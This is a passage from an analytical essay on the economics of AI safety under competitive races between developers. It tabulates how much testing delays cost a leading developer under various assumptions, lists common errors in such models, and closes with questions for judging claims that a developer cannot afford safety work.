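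In the base case, the extra safety work lowers the leader's expected value by about 5 percent. The leader loses 7.2 percent through the contest and 0.7 percent because its payoff comes three months later, but gains 1 percent from fewer incidents and 1.9 percent from a lower risk of catastrophe.

In the table, restraint counts as "cheap" if it lowers expected value by less than a tenth and as "ruinous" if it lowers it by more than half. The percentages in the first four rows cover only the contest.

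| Assumptions | Result | Verdict | A single change that flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.075, one round of tests | 7% lost | Cheap | κ above about 0.11 takes the loss past a tenth |
| κ = 1, one round of tests | 30% lost | Neither cheap nor ruinous | One month of tests instead of three: 4% lost, cheap |
| First to arrive always wins, one round of tests | Nothing lost | Cheap | Five months of tests instead of three: 75% lost, ruinous |
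| κ = 1, θ = 1.28, research waits for tests before every release | 75% lost if the prize is decided three generations later | Ruinous | Research continues during the tests: under 1% lost, cheap |
| The least careful developer sets the danger for everyone | Total risk unchanged | Futile | Rivals run the same tests |
| The rival keeps racing after it draws level | A short safe interval, then the race resumes | Largely futile | The rival slows down too |

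None of these results shows whether the developer can pay its bills. Even with a comfortable lead, it could fail if a large payment for chips came due during the tests and investors refused to cover it.

### Where such assessments go wrong

Gan's κ is a fitted parameter that can be mistaken for a finding. Its value is 0.075 when fitted to a research share of 50 percent, 0.061 at 25 percent and 0.082 at 75 percent. Fitting it to a 36-month race gives 0.096. The leader's loss stays between 6 and 9 percent across these values, but they all depend on the same explanation of why developers race. No κ fits if the race is shorter than about 13 months. Treating 0.075 as a measurement probably understates the loss from restraint, since moderately higher values all increase that loss.

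Holding rivals fixed can make an assessment overstate or understate what a developer loses through restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh describe an imaginary firm that always expects its rival's technology to stay where it is. The firm overestimates what it will earn by continuing, so it stops too late. Someone who makes the same mistake in an assessment overstates the loss from restraint. For a leader in a steep contest, holding rivals fixed understates the loss, because a pause gives discouraged rivals a reason to speed up.

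A third mistake is to study only symmetric equilibria, in which identical developers make identical choices. Gan lists this among the model's limits, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* does the same for its assumption that firms are alike. The simplification does little harm in a flat contest, where both columns of the earlier table show 7 percent. In a decisive contest, it greatly exaggerates how much a developer loses by restraint if it isn't in a close race, because a leader with time to spare would still win and a laggard would have lost anyway.

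Models that leave out customer revenue understate the cost of a late release because they don't count lost sales. They can also overstate what is at stake in the race, since a company with a profitable business still has income if it loses. Gan accepts that including revenue could change both how fast developers move and how well off everyone ends up.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model ends the race as soon as one side succeeds, although the loser might carry on and build its own system. If there will be other contests and leads fade between them, treating one race as the last makes a single delay look more harmful than it is. Revenue from each version of an AI model falls rapidly, which suggests that winning one release has so far secured little of the following year's business. If leads grow instead, the same simplification makes a delay look less harmful than it is, because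 the lost months keep putting the developer further behind after the modelled race ends.

Models of races between states usually exaggerate what a company loses by coming second. Tan argues that states will dismantle their safeguards if they see coming second as an infinite geopolitical loss. A company that comes second keeps its customers and staff, and its government can bind its domestic rivals to a common rule. RAND, a US research organisation that modelled the race to AGI as a competition between countries, cautions that its model doesn't capture the full complexity of today's race. Using a number from a race between countries can also lead a company to underestimate what it would lose by holding back. For example, the AI Futures Project's estimate of a four-to-eight-month lead is for countries. A company that assumed its own lead was eight months might test for five and find that its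 nearest domestic rival had already released its model.

### Questions to ask of any claim about affordability

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a competitive disadvantage to firms that put speed first. The same is true in nearly every model discussed so far, including those in which the disadvantage is tiny. So a reader needs answers to more specific questions to judge whether a developer "cannot afford" safety.

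1. What would the developer lose? It might be a one-time prize, market share, the ability to finance the next model, or influence over the field. A claim about one doesn't establish the others.
2. How long is the delay in months, and does research stop during it? A share of compute or a number of staff isn't yet a cost in speed.
3. Is the developer ahead, level or behind, and how does it know? Public releases may say little about what rivals have in-house.
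4. Where does the value of a head start come from? If someone fitted or assumed it, ask what it implies for a delay of a year, and whether that is believable.
5. Will the developer do the extra work once or before every release, and do leads in this market grow or fade?
6. When will rivals find out, how much could they speed up in the time left, and what will they do once they have caught up?
7. Does the estimate include lost sales, and does it also include avoided accidents and the developer's own share of a common catastrophe?
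8. Is the complaint that safety would ruin the developer, or that it would achieve too little? If it is the second, how much would the same measure achieve if it bound every developer?
9. Which single assumption, if changed, would reverse the conclusion, and what evidence is there for it?
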